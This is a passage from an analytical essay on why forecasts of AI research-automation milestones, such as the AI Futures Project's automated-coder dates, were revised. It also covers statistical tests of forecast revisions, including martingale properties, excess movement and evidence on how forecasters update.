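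These items are rounded, and making the corrections in another order would probably divide the five years differently. For example, extra help from AI is worth less if computing power limits how much researchers can do, so correcting either one alters the effect of correcting the other. There is no entry for time passed because a single run with fixed inputs has only one arrival date, and eight months of waiting can't move that date as it would move a probability distribution.

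Most of the change in the date came from correcting the old model, which gives no reason to think that AI companies were doing worse than in April. A reader who treated the whole change as evidence about AI would wrongly conclude that progress had slowed dramatically. The correction still counts as an update, because the group left the old forecast to be judged on its original terms.

The forecasters' own dates moved by less than the model's. Lifland had already allowed for errors in the old model, and he made a smaller allowance for errors in the new one. That allowance and a concern about shortages of training data put his median for an AC at mid-2032, compared with the model's late 2030. Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that the AC was no more than five years away, but he mostly deferred to the model. Two people can therefore adopt the same new model and change their published dates by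 different amounts, so "replaced model" and "changed judgement" need separate entries for each forecaster.

### The April 2026 revision

Three months later the group moved its dates earlier again. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed four main reasons, which fall under different causes.

| Stated reason | Cause |
|---|---|
| METR's new set of tasks | Re-measured past data |
| Results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 | New observations |
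| A shorter doubling time for the time horizon | Judgement, based on both of the above and further analysis of old data |
| A lower required time horizon for an AC (Kokotajlo only) | Judgement, prompted by Opus 4.6 |

The first three overlap, so adding up a separate effect for each would count some evidence twice. For models released since 2023, METR estimated a doubling time of 165 days with its old tasks and 131 with the new ones, or about 5.4 and 4.3 months. If Kokotajlo and Lifland had copied METR's trend, the new tasks would have accounted for most of their cut, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5, before anyone tested a new model. They didn't do exactly that, since METR's figures are for a 50% success rate and the group uses 80%, but the comparison suggests that a good part of the "faster progress" came from remeasuring earlier progress.

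The effect of Kokotajlo's lower threshold is easier to isolate. Cutting the required time horizon from three years to one removes log₂ 3, or about 1.6, doublings. That brings the AC about 6 months nearer at his new pace of four months per doubling, or nearly 9 months nearer at his old pace of 5.5 months. Averaging over the two orders in which the changes in pace and threshold can be applied gives about 7.5 months. His median moved by around a year and a half in total, so on this simple calculation, between a third and a half of the move came from a new opinion about what the milestone requires.

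The full model may give a different answer. Kokotajlo removed the last doublings before the AC, which are the quickest under faster-than-exponential growth. Suppose the old threshold was ten doublings away, the first takes four months, and each takes 0.92 times as long as the one before, which is the median the group chose for the new model. Removing the last 1.6 doublings brings the AC forward by only about three months. AI help with research would shorten those last doublings further, while slower growth in computing power would lengthen them. The median of many simulations can also move by a different amount from any single run.

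Opus 4.6 affected the forecast twice, as a new point on METR's trend and as Kokotajlo's reason for lowering the threshold. This is legitimate if he saw something in the model that its time horizon didn't capture, such as how useful it was in real software work. If he was impressed mainly because it could do longer tasks, he counted the same evidence twice. The published reasons don't show which of these happened.

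A small revision can also be the net result of large changes that cancel out. The AI Futures Project said its dates moved only slightly in August, but it had added two ways to estimate when the AC would arrive, one based on AI's help to programmers and the other on company revenue. It had also replaced an approximation that was making some of the model's dates too early. Kokotajlo found it reassuring that all three methods gave similar dates. That agreement is weaker support if people see the results while choosing their inputs. The group tried to avoid this, but it disclosed that Lifland had seen results from a simpler version before setting his estimates of AI's help to programmers.

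### When the measurements change

New measurements of old systems can move a date even though nothing has happened since the last forecast. METR's new set of tasks cut the estimated doubling time from 165 to 131 days, which moves the forecast for a milestone ten doublings away 340 days earlier.

The trend became steeper because the new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised those of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, by 55% and 11%. No single conversion factor can turn the old series into the new one. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the trend now describes a slightly different quantity. It considers the change worthwhile because the new set is better overall.

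The size of the revision also depends on the period used. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about 196 days with either set of tasks, although METR had to use its old estimates for the earliest models in both cases. A forecaster extrapolating from that whole period would have had almost no reason to change the doubling time, while one extrapolating from 2023 onwards would have had to shorten it by a fifth.

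The best way to connect the old and new series is to make a forecast from each, using the same AI models and the same cut-off date. The difference between the two forecasts is the effect of re-measurement. Adding the newest models then shows the effect of new observations. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* keeps both series available, but this comparison is possible only for the 14 of the old series' 33 models that METR re-tested.

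Time horizons have also become harder to measure as AI has improved. A test needs some tasks that the system fails, and the newest models can do most of METR's. The January set has 31 tasks that should take a person eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) discussed an estimated time horizon of roughly 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range spans 3.6 doublings, or more than 14 months of progress if the time horizon doubles every four months. A later measurement within that range could move a forecast date by months even if the model had not changed.

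In November 2026 METR changed the tasks again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones that depend on judgement. In one, AI models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the results useful. Adding such tasks could lower a model's measured time horizon even if the model hasn't become worse. It might also make the measure a better guide to when an automated researcher will arrive, so moving a forecast later after such a change wouldn't necessarily be a mistake.

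A different statistical method can change estimates of AI progress even when the tasks stay the same. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. It found that tasks that take people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who counts doublings as equal steps would overestimate how much AI improved across the 2-to-30-minute range. Outside that range, the usual assumption fits fairly well.

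The AI 2027 group's estimate of how much AI speeds up research is a harder case, because it depends heavily on judgement. It did badly in the February grading largely because Lifland and Kokotajlo had lowered their estimate for early 2025. As a result, their new estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as their original estimate for the start of the year.

Suppose a scenario begins with AI making research 30% faster and expects this to reach 60% a year later. After that year, the forecaster decides that the starting figure was really 10% and the current one is 30%. There has been no progress from the original starting figure, but on the corrected figures the speed-up has tripled, when the scenario expected it only to double. The world is a year behind the scenario but isn't moving more slowly, so the forecaster should delay later events by about a year instead of stretching the whole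 calendar. In August the AI Futures Project made a similar point about its own figures, accepting that reality was behind schedule on this measure but finding "pace" a less natural way to describe it.

### When the milestone changes

The AI Futures Project's main coding milestone in April 2025 was the superhuman coder. Its December post defines this as an AI as productive as a leading company's whole coding staff would be if every member were as good as the best one, worked 30 times faster and had 30 copies. The automated coder (AC) is clearly an easier target because, using up to 5% of the company's computing power, it only has to match the company's present human coders working without AI.

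The two milestones can be compared because the group used the new model to forecast both. With Lifland's parameters, it gave a median of late 2030 for the AC and about 2032 for the superhuman coder. The AC date therefore doesn't continue the old series, and a reader who compared it with the old model's date for the superhuman coder would have missed more than a year of the delay. The AC may well be the better milestone, since a company could stop needing human programmers long before it had anything like 900 times its best coding staff.

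The Superhuman AI Researcher, or SAR, is easier to misread because its name stayed the same when its definition changed. The group's earlier definition required an AI to match a company's best researchers if they were 30 times faster and 30 times as numerous. The definition in the December model requires an AI only to match the best researchers, using a limited share of the company's computing power. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues forecast a SAR for 2027 using something much closer to the newer definition. Comparing that date with a 2025 forecast for the older SAR would overstate how bullish the group had become.

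To compare forecasts of two different milestones, a reader needs a forecast of both made by the same person, with the same model, on the same day. The reader can then use the gap between those two dates to convert an old forecast of one milestone into an approximate date for the other. The date is approximate because the gap can change. If AI starts to speed up research substantially, the wait between the two milestones may shrink from two years to a few months, and the old gap would be far too long.

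Without such a pair of forecasts, the comparison may be impossible. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives a median of late 2032 for automating more than 99% of AI research and development. It simplifies the group's model, uses deliberately conservative assumptions, and forecasts a different milestone. Kokotajlo's median for the AC at the time was late 2029. Nobody could tell from these two dates how much of the three-year gap came from the difference in milestone and how much from the difference in model.

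### When the condition changes

In August 2026 the group decided to forecast only what would happen if AI development went as fast as technically feasible, because it thought this more informative than guessing how likely governments were to slow it down. The choice is reasonable for readers who want to know how much time there would be without intervention, but it makes the forecasts less useful for predicting what will happen.

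The two kinds of forecast are related as follows:

*chance of arrival = (chance of no slowdown × chance of arrival without one) + (chance of a slowdown × chance of arrival with one)*

Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 without a slowdown and a 20% chance with one, and thinks a slowdown has a 25% chance. The overall chance is 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 20% = 50%. If the forecaster switches from publishing the overall figure to publishing only the no-slowdown figure, the published chance rises from 50% to 60% and the median date moves earlier, with no new evidence about AI.

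A forecaster can make forecasts comparable across this change by publishing all three inputs. A reader who has only the conditional forecast and the chance of a slowdown can still calculate limits on the overall chance. In the example, it would be 45% if a slowdown prevented arrival by 2030 and 60% if a slowdown made no difference.

Even this is difficult for the AI 2027 group's older forecasts, because the group hadn't settled on a condition. The August decision should have moved the date earlier for anyone who had been allowing for a slowdown, but it changed nothing for those who had already assumed there would be none. The group didn't publish an estimate of the effect for each person, so part of the August revision could be a change of condition, and the size of that part could differ between Kokotajlo and Lifland.

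The wording changed again in November, when Lifland and colleagues assumed "no substantial deliberate slowdown". If a leading company ran short of money and postponed a large training run, the November forecast would probably still apply, because nobody would have slowed development deliberately, but the August forecast would not, because development would no longer be going as fast as technically feasible.

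The same post called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement. Its forecasts were therefore of what would happen if companies and governments did not change course as the authors wanted. The more likely such a pause becomes, the further these conditional dates will be from the dates when anyone should expect the milestones.

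## Testing a series of revisions for bias and excess movement

A reader needs the forecaster's data and model to work out what caused a revision. But a list of old forecasts is enough to test the revisions, because good revisions follow a statistical pattern whatever the evidence was.

Suppose a forecaster has raised the chance of a driverless bus network by five points every quarter for two years, and expects, on average, to raise it by another five next quarter. The forecaster should add those five points today. If past revisions help predict the average size of the next one, the current forecast leaves out information the forecaster already has.

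### Why the next revision should average zero

Let *Z* equal 1 if the network arrives by the end of 2030 and 0 if it doesn't. The forecast at time *t* is the expected value of *Z* given everything the forecaster knows then, written *pₜ = E[Z | Iₜ]*. The average of all the forecasts that might replace it is

*E[pₜ₊₁ | Iₜ] = E[ E[Z | Iₜ₊₁] | Iₜ ] = E[Z | Iₜ] = pₜ*

The middle step is the law of iterated expectations. The current forecast equals the average of the forecasts the forecaster would make after each thing they might learn next, weighted by how likely they are to learn it. A sequence with this property is a *martingale*. The forecaster already knows their past revisions, so the next revision should average zero whatever the earlier ones were.

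The zero is only an average, so a forecast can still be more likely to fall than to rise.

The derivation also assumes that the forecaster forgets nothing and that *Z* keeps its meaning. If the forecaster redefines the milestone or adds a condition, the old and new numbers belong to different series, and a tester has to split the record there. The AI Futures Project created such a break when it settled its condition in August 2026.

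### Which number to test

The probability of arrival by a fixed year is a martingale. The mean date is also a martingale, because the same derivation works with the arrival date in place of *Z*. The derivation doesn't work for the median, which isn't an expected value.

The milestone in the earlier example has a constant hazard of 0.1 a year, so its mean wait is 10 years. It has a 9.5% chance of arriving in the first year, and if it does, it arrives about half a year in on average. Otherwise, the mean wait is still 10 years, counted from the end of that year.

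| Years from the start | Now | A year later, if it arrived | A year later, if it didn't | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 6.93 | 0.49 | 7.93 | 7.22 |
| Mean | 10 | 0.49 | 11 | 10 |

The forecaster has done nothing wrong, but we should expect their median to move later by 0.29 years. A test that treats medians as a martingale would eventually flag this forecaster as biased.

The mean stays at 10 only if the tester includes the cases in which the milestone arrived. In the other 90% of cases, the mean moves a year later, just as the median does. Forecasts for milestones that still haven't arrived will therefore tend to drift later, even if every forecaster is excellent. To avoid this, the tester should choose the milestones before knowing which ones arrived.

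The mean date is rarely usable, because most forecasts leave some chance that the milestone will never arrive. The remaining option is to test the probability of arrival by a fixed year. If a forecaster publishes whole distributions, a tester can take the original median date and read the chance of arrival by that date from every later forecast. This series starts at 50% and ends at 0% or 100%.

### Correlation between successive revisions

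The economist William Nordhaus based a test on this idea. A forecast is *weakly efficient* if it uses all the information in the forecaster's own past forecasts. Each revision should then be uncorrelated with earlier ones. To test this, an analyst subtracts each forecast from the next and calculates the correlation between neighbouring differences.

Positive correlation between successive revisions suggests that the forecaster responds too slowly. Suppose new evidence justifies moving from 40% to 60%, but the forecaster covers only half the remaining distance each quarter, going to 50%, then 55%, then 57.5%. Anyone who noticed this pattern could predict the next revision. Negative correlation suggests that the forecaster overshoots and then comes back.

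Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, applied the test to forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices. Of 51 tests, 50 showed positive correlation. About half should have been positive if the forecasters were efficient. The tests may not have been independent of each other, but such a lopsided result is hard to attribute to chance.

The result may not carry over to milestone dates. A forecast of next year's oil price can be checked on a known day, but a milestone has no set date, and its forecast can move later simply because the milestone hasn't happened yet.

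The test also has practical problems. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, point out that the analyst must choose the length of a period, and a forecaster who corrects an overreaction after two periods may pass if the analyst compares only neighbouring periods. Revisions also tend to shrink as a forecast nears certainty, which makes the usual formulas unreliable. In simulations with 100 series from rational forecasters, an ordinary correlation test at the 5% level wrongly rejected rationality 67% of the time. A version that allows for the changing size of revisions reduced the rate to about 5%.

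Clements (1997), in *Evaluating the rationality of fixed-event forecasts*, considers forecasters for whom errors in one direction are worse than errors in the other. A forecaster who would rather warn too early than too late may publish a date earlier than their mean estimate, and reduce the margin as their uncertainty shrinks. Their published dates would then drift later even though their beliefs were sound.

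### Movement should match the uncertainty removed

Augenblick and Rabin's test compares how much forecasters changed their minds to how much they learned. *Movement* is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast probability, *p*. *Uncertainty* is *p(1 − p)*, which is largest at 50% and zero at 0 or 100%. For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast goes from *p* to *q*, then

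*(q − p)² − [p(1 − p) − q(1 − q)] = (2p − 1)(p − q)*

The left side is movement minus the fall in uncertainty, which is called *excess movement*. On the right, *2p − 1* is known once the forecast *p* is made, and *p − q* averages zero because the forecast is a martingale. Excess movement therefore averages zero at every step, whatever the evidence.

Suppose a forecaster gives the probability that two fair coins, tossed one after the other, will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first coin lands tails, the forecast falls to zero and stays there, for a total movement of 1/16. If the first lands heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0 or 100%, for a total of 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

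Now take a forecaster who gives a milestone a 40% chance of arriving by 2030 and then revises to 50%, 35%, 30% and 60%.

| Revision | Squared change | Fall in *p(1 − p)* | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.50 | 0.0100 | −0.0100 | 0.020 |
| 0.50 to 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.0225 | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.30 | 0.0025 | 0.0175 | −0.015 |
| 0.30 to 0.60 | 0.0900 | −0.0300 | 0.120 |
| Total | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

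The forecaster has revised the forecast four times and is as uncertain as at the start, since 40% and 60% are equally far from 50%. All the movement is therefore excess. Nearly all of it comes from the jump from 30% to 60%, because the test mainly detects drift back towards 50%. It can't detect anything wrong with a revision that starts at 50%. If a forecaster went from 50% to 75% every time, the next revision would be perfectly predictable, but excess movement would be zero.

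An excess of 0.125 in one series is weak evidence. Rational forecasters also have unlucky runs in which the news keeps reversing.

### The lifetime total

Foster and Stine (2021), in *Threshold Martingales and the Evolution of Forecasts*, derive how much a forecast should move in total before the answer is known. They track the probability that a future quantity will fall below a fixed threshold, such as the probability that a milestone's date will fall before 2031. If the forecast starts at *p*, its squared changes up to the day the answer is known should add up, on average, to *p(1 − p)*. A forecast starting at 50% therefore has an expected total of 0.25, whether the forecaster revises it weekly or once a year.

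This follows because a martingale's revisions are uncorrelated, so their expected squares add up to the variance of the final answer. That answer is 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so its variance is *p(1 − p)*.

An analyst can also track the total while the question is still open by adding the movement so far to the current *p(1 − p)*, which is the movement still expected. This sum is the current forecast of total movement, so it is a martingale. In the example above, it starts at 0.24 and ends at 0.125 + 0.24 = 0.365, so the forecaster is on course for about 50% more movement than expected at the start.

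The lifetime total can vary widely from one outcome to another, as the driverless buses show. Their chance of arriving by the end of 2030 began at 45%, which gives an expected total of 0.2475. If the forecaster learns each year only whether the network has arrived, there are five possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance | Total movement |
|---|---|---|
| Arrives in 2027 | 8% | 0.303 |
| Arrives in 2028 | 15% | 0.360 |
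| Arrives in 2029 | 12% | 0.526 |
| Arrives in 2030 | 10% | 0.749 |
| Doesn't arrive by the end of 2030 | 55% | 0.057 |

The totals, weighted by their probabilities, average 0.2475, as they should. But in the most likely outcome, the forecast falls to zero with less than a quarter of the expected movement. An analyst would conclude that the same forecasters were too sluggish after studying only milestones that missed their deadlines, or too jumpy after studying only those that arrived in time.

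Foster and Stine's other checks are mostly visual. One is to plot later forecasts against earlier ones for many events. The points should cluster around the diagonal. They also plot the running total of squared changes, which shows when information arrived. In their experience, too much movement is more common than too little.

### What the tests have found

Augenblick and Rabin applied their test to three large collections of probabilities. In the last column, a rational forecaster should average 1.

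| Source of the forecasts | Size | Movement ÷ uncertainty removed |
|---|---|---|
| Volunteers forecasting world events, 2011–2014 | 593,218 forecasts on 291 events | 1.20 |
| An algorithm on the baseball website Fangraphs | 926,083 forecasts on 11,753 games | 0.93 |
| Odds on the betting exchange Betfair during matches | 7.4 million prices on 286,257 events | 1.05 |

The volunteers' forecasts moved 20% more than their reduction in uncertainty justified. Reporting noise is unlikely to explain the excess, because for forecasts near 50% the noise would have needed a standard deviation of about 13 percentage points. Some people also seem consistently more prone to excess movement. Among volunteers who made an above-average number of forecasts, excess movement in the first half of a year correlated at 0.71 with excess movement in the second half.

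The betting market came close to the ideal, and got closer, to 1.01, when Augenblick and Rabin removed very small trades. Fangraphs' forecasts moved slightly too little.

These findings seem to conflict with Nordhaus's, because his forecasters revised too gradually and the volunteers changed their minds too much. But Nordhaus studied forecasts of economic quantities, while the volunteers gave probabilities and were paid for taking part, whether or not they were accurate. So it isn't safe to assume which way a forecaster of AI milestones will err.

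### Testing whole distributions

A single probability or mean leaves out most of a forecast. Wilkinson and Ferro (2026), in *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales*, test entire distributions instead. For two successive forecasts of the same event, the procedure is as follows:

1. Draw a date at random from the newer forecast.
2. Find that date's percentile in the older forecast.
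3. Repeat for each pair of neighbouring forecasts. For the last forecast, use the date on which the event really happened.
4. Check whether the percentiles are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and are independent of each other.

Suppose the bus forecaster publishes a new table after a successful trial, and the analyst draws a random year from it and gets 2029. In the old table, 2029 covers the 23rd to the 35th percentile, so the analyst picks a random percentile in that range. A successful trial tends to produce low percentiles and a failed one high percentiles. If the forecaster revises properly, the low and high percentiles balance out over many forecasts.

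The method can detect that a forecast's spread is wrong even when its mean is correct. In one of Wilkinson and Ferro's examples, the outcome is the sum of several random shocks, and the forecaster believes that each shock has twice its true standard deviation. The forecaster's mean is correct at every stage, so the revisions pass Nordhaus's test, but every distribution is too wide. As a result, the percentiles bunch around 50. The effect is weak at first. The relevant variance is 92.5% of what it should be with ten shocks still to come, and 62.5% with two. For a milestone decades away, an analyst would need many series to notice the problem.

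Unlike the mean date, the method can also handle "never", which an analyst can treat as later than every date. It needs no further assumptions about how the forecasts behave. Wilkinson and Ferro know of no such test for the weak efficiency of point forecasts.

The test can still miss inconsistencies. The paper gives an example of three forecasts in which each neighbouring pair passes but the first and third are inconsistent, so it is worth rerunning the test with some forecasts skipped. Because the test uses random draws, two analysts with the same forecasts can also get somewhat different results.

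### The runs in Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians

The AI Futures Project's history of Kokotajlo's and Lifland's AGI medians seems well suited to these tests. Up to January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved earlier four times and then later four times. Lifland's moved earlier five times and then later twice, not counting a half-year shift in January 2026 that may be only rounding. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues moved both medians earlier.

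One crude check is to ask how often the same moves, shuffled into random order, would change direction so rarely.

| Record | Moves in order | Chance of so few changes of direction |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo to January 2026 | 4 earlier, 4 later | 3% |
| The same, treating "around 2030" and "December 2030" as one view | 4 earlier, 3 later | 6% |
| Kokotajlo to April 2026, with all moves counted | 4 earlier, 4 later, 1 earlier | 7% |
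| Lifland to January 2026 | 5 earlier, 2 later | 10% |
| Lifland to April 2026 | 5 earlier, 2 later, 1 earlier | 29% |

The 3% is weaker evidence of bias than it seems. It more than doubles after one more revision, and doubles if two vague statements are counted as one. It is also too low to begin with, because people usually do this calculation after noticing a run. Besides, a rational forecaster's revisions don't have to be in random order, particularly when the forecasts are medians and the milestone hasn't arrived.

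Nordhaus's test works no better. Lifland's successive revisions are correlated, but around 70% of the total comes from one pair, the moves from 2060 to 2050 and from 2050 to 2038. The largest pair in Kokotajlo's record is two moves of twenty years each, and both depend on medians that the group inferred from other numbers.

The movement test needs comparable probabilities, and the history contains few. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave human-level AI a 30% chance of arriving by 2040, and in early 2020 he raised it to 40%. That is a movement of 0.01 and a *rise* in uncertainty of 0.03, for an excess of 0.04, but any single revision towards 50% gives a positive excess.

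The size of the revisions in years proves little by itself. Augenblick and Rabin show that any series of expected values, however wild, could be a rational forecaster's most likely path if the possible outcomes are extreme enough. The forecaster's uncertainty about the date limits the movement of the mean date, because the expected total of the mean's squared changes equals the variance at the start. A forecast with a standard deviation of ten years has a variance of 100, which allows 25 revisions of two years each. Both men's distributions had long tails of late dates, so moves of a year or two were small compared with their stated uncertainty.

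Their uncertainty may also grow for a while. A reader asked whether another year of data should make the date of an Automated Coder less uncertain. The reply on the AI Futures Project blog was that it should in expectation, "or else we're messing something up", but that the uncertainty could easily increase instead. If progress looked slow, the forecast would spread over more years in the late tail.

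Most of the two authors' recorded moves were towards earlier dates, which contradicts the accusation that they only ever push the date away. But the long run of these moves before 2025 could mean either that both men were slow to accept how fast AI was improving, or that they responded properly each time to new evidence that happened to point the same way.

A single milestone can't show whether a forecaster updates too slowly. If AGI is going to arrive early, the evidence will tend to point that way, and even a perfect forecaster's probability of an early arrival will tend to rise over the years, which looks like slow updating. Across many unrelated milestones, some will come sooner than expected and others later, so these drifts should cancel out. If the forecaster is slow, successive revisions will still be correlated.

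### How many forecasts a test needs

A single series can fail the movement test only if the forecaster is very erratic. For a forecast that starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin prove that a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of total movement above about 2.07 over the forecast's lifetime. They suspect the true cut-off is nearer 1.31. To pass 2.07, someone would have to go from 50% to 80% and then swing between 80% and 20% six times. No total is low enough to reject a single series for moving too little, since a rational forecast can reach the right answer in tiny steps.

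With many series, analysts can use an ordinary test of whether average excess movement is zero. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this only if total movement is at least 3. A forecast that starts at 50% adds an average of 0.25 to that total, so the test needs about 12 finished milestones, or about 34 if the forecasts start at 10%.

That makes the test valid, but its *power*, the chance that it detects a flawed forecaster, can still be low. Augenblick and Rabin simulated forecasters with known flaws. Each forecaster started every series at 50% and received a long sequence of clues that were right 75% of the time.

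| Flaw | Caught with 10 series | With 30 | With 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives new evidence 0.85 of its proper weight | 13% | 25% | 63% |
| Gives new evidence 1.2 times its proper weight | 10% | 23% | 62% |
| Gives earlier beliefs 0.95 of their proper weight | 9% | 25% | 70% |
| Gives earlier beliefs 1.2 times their proper weight | 38% | 76% | 100% |

The test also flags about 5% of flawless forecasters, so with ten series it barely helps detect the first three flaws. The best correlation test did worse on all four. With 100 series, it detected the forecaster who underweights new evidence only 14% of the time. Correlation tests should do better with other habits, such as overreacting to news and correcting the overreaction in the next forecast.

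The usual solution is to pool forecasts of many events. Clements shows that pooling makes Nordhaus's test more powerful when each event has only a few forecasts. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, pooled about 1,200 adjustments made between 1978 and 1982 to four major forecasters' predictions and the consensus forecast.

Pooling helps much less if the same news causes all the revisions. METR's report on Anthropic could lead a forecaster to revise his dates for the Automated Coder, the Superhuman AI Researcher and TED-AI together, so those three series contain little more information than one. Kokotajlo and Lifland also don't count as two independent forecasters, since they share a model and discuss the same evidence. The chances of arrival by 2028, 2030 and 2035 from one distribution overlap heavily too. A proper test of either man would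 need dozens of forecasts on largely unrelated subjects and a record of how he revised each one.

### What passing or failing means

A forecaster can pass every test of this kind and still be badly wrong. If they say 30% every month and never look at the news, their movement and uncertainty reduction are both zero until the outcome is known. The tests also rarely detect someone who starts from the wrong probability but revises it correctly. In Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, even with 100 series, the movement test detected a forecaster who started at 60% instead of 50% only 6% of the time, which is about the rate of false alarms.

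Wilkinson and Ferro point out that a consistent series of forecasts for one event would probably still pass their test if it were scored against the outcome of an unrelated event, because only the last percentile would change. They therefore describe the test as mainly a check of whether successive forecasts are consistent with each other. Checking accuracy requires a separate comparison with what happened.

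Good calibration doesn't guarantee passing the movement test either. For example, a forecaster might remember only the latest clue. If each clue is right 75% of the time, the events this forecaster rates at 75% will happen 75% of the time. But the forecast will keep jumping between 25% and 75%, so it will eventually fail the test.

Failing the test doesn't reveal a forecaster's motive. The Fangraphs algorithm failed even though it had no reputation to protect. It estimates a baseball team's chance of winning from past games in similar situations. Augenblick and Rabin suggest that it may fail because baseball has changed since those games, or because its categories ignore some of the earlier play.

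Careless reporting can also make a rational forecaster fail the test. In one simulation, rounding such a forecaster's forecasts to the nearest 10% produced 9% too much movement, while rounding to the nearest 5% made almost no difference.

Even an honest correction can count against a forecaster. When the AI 2027 group fixed bugs in the model that titotal had criticised, the chance it gave to a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The correction adds 0.0625 to movement but removes only 0.0375 of uncertainty, so the group does worse on this test than if it had left the bugs in.

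## How forecasters revise in practice, and why they err

People who revise a forecast rarely work through Bayes' rule. They read some news, judge how much it matters and choose a new number. In an experiment, researchers can measure how far off that judgement is, because they know exactly how strong the evidence is.

### Weak evidence and strong evidence

In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) tested 500 people online. A computer picked a green or a purple deck of cards with equal probability. Participants knew how many diamonds and spades each deck held, saw one card from the chosen deck, and estimated the chance that the deck was green. If diamonds made up 60% of the green deck and 40% of the purple one, seeing a diamond should have raised their estimate from 50% to 60%. The researchers varied the mix of cards to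 test 16 strengths of evidence, from almost uninformative to nearly conclusive.

Participants overreacted to weak evidence and underreacted to strong evidence. They switched from one error to the other at evidence that should have moved them to about 64%. Their answers roughly fitted a formula:

*perceived strength = 0.88 × (true strength)^0.76*

Strength here is the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, the ratio that multiplies the odds in Bayes' rule. The formula gives these results for someone who starts at 50%.

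| Correct new forecast | Typical new forecast |
|---|---|
| 51% | 52% |
| 55% | 56% |
| 64% | 64% |
| 75% | 72% |
| 90% | 83% |
| 95% | 88% |

The weakest evidence moved people about twice as far as it should have, though the overreactions were small in percentage points. Participants who did better on a short reasoning test or had more practice at the task made smaller errors in both directions. When participants could buy cards, they bought too many weak ones and too few strong ones. They also gave too little weight to the number of cards when they saw several at once.

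Most news about a milestone years away is weak evidence. These results suggest that forecasters tend to overreact to a single product launch and underreact to a long run of launches that all point the same way.

Augenblick and colleagues found a similar pattern in markets, using more than 5 million bets on sports and 4 million daily prices of options on the S&P 500 stock index. Nobody knows the true strength of market news, so they used the time left until the outcome as a substitute. Today's news usually reveals little about where the index will be in three months and a lot about where it will be tomorrow. When the outcome was far off, prices moved more than the fall in uncertainty justified. In the last two weeks before an option expired, its price moved by the right amount or too little.

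The market evidence is less direct because option prices also reflect how much traders dislike risk. Milestone forecasters, unlike the participants with the cards, must work out for themselves how strong each piece of evidence is.

### Small steps in forecasting tournaments

The Good Judgment Project ran a forecasting tournament on world politics from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues studied 515 of its forecasters and 481 of its questions. They compared how each person revised on one half of the questions with how accurate that person was on the other half, so that a lucky run on a few questions couldn't create a link between the two.

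They scored accuracy by squared error, on a scale where a perfect forecast gets 0, a forecast of 50% gets 0.5 and a wrong forecast made with complete certainty gets 2.

| Habit of revising | Average score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Small and frequent | 0.292 |
| Large and frequent | 0.374 |
| Small and infrequent | 0.394 |
| Large and infrequent | 0.432 |

The average forecaster revised once per question, by about 20 percentage points. "Superforecasters", the project's title for its top 2% each year, revised about four times per question, by 11 points each time.

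Around 65% of the forecasters in the study would have done better with larger revisions. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Smaller revisions made the scores up to 4% worse, and larger ones made them about 0.3% better. Forecasters who revised in small steps did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. Those who revised often started no better than anyone else but improved as they went along.

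Training had a similar effect. The project randomly assigned about half the participants to an hour of instruction, which included advice to start from how often similar events had happened before. The instruction didn't include advice to make small revisions, but trained forecasters made revisions that were about 12% smaller and were 8–10% more accurate.

Revising a forecast can improve it even when nothing new has happened. *Forecasters Who Think Again Are More Accurate* (Karvetski, 2022) compared first forecasts with revised forecasts made on the same question and the same day, using 25 questions and 2,274 forecasters. The revised forecasts were 23% more accurate. People who revise may simply be more diligent, so Karvetski also compared people with themselves. The largest gains came when someone revised on the day of their first forecast. Some had misread the question or entered the wrong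 number, some did more research, and others had read other forecasters' views. A forecaster who publishes a correction a week later, with no new data, may therefore be improving the forecast.

### From three-month questions to distant milestones

Half of the questions in the tournament were open for less than 81 days, so forecasters learned the answers within months and could change their methods. But someone who forecasts a milestone for 2035 may wait nine years for one answer.

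Atanasov and colleagues warn that their results may not hold where large shifts are common, as in clinical drug trials, which publish a few highly informative results. AI forecasting is somewhat similar, since a new model can settle a months-old question in a day.

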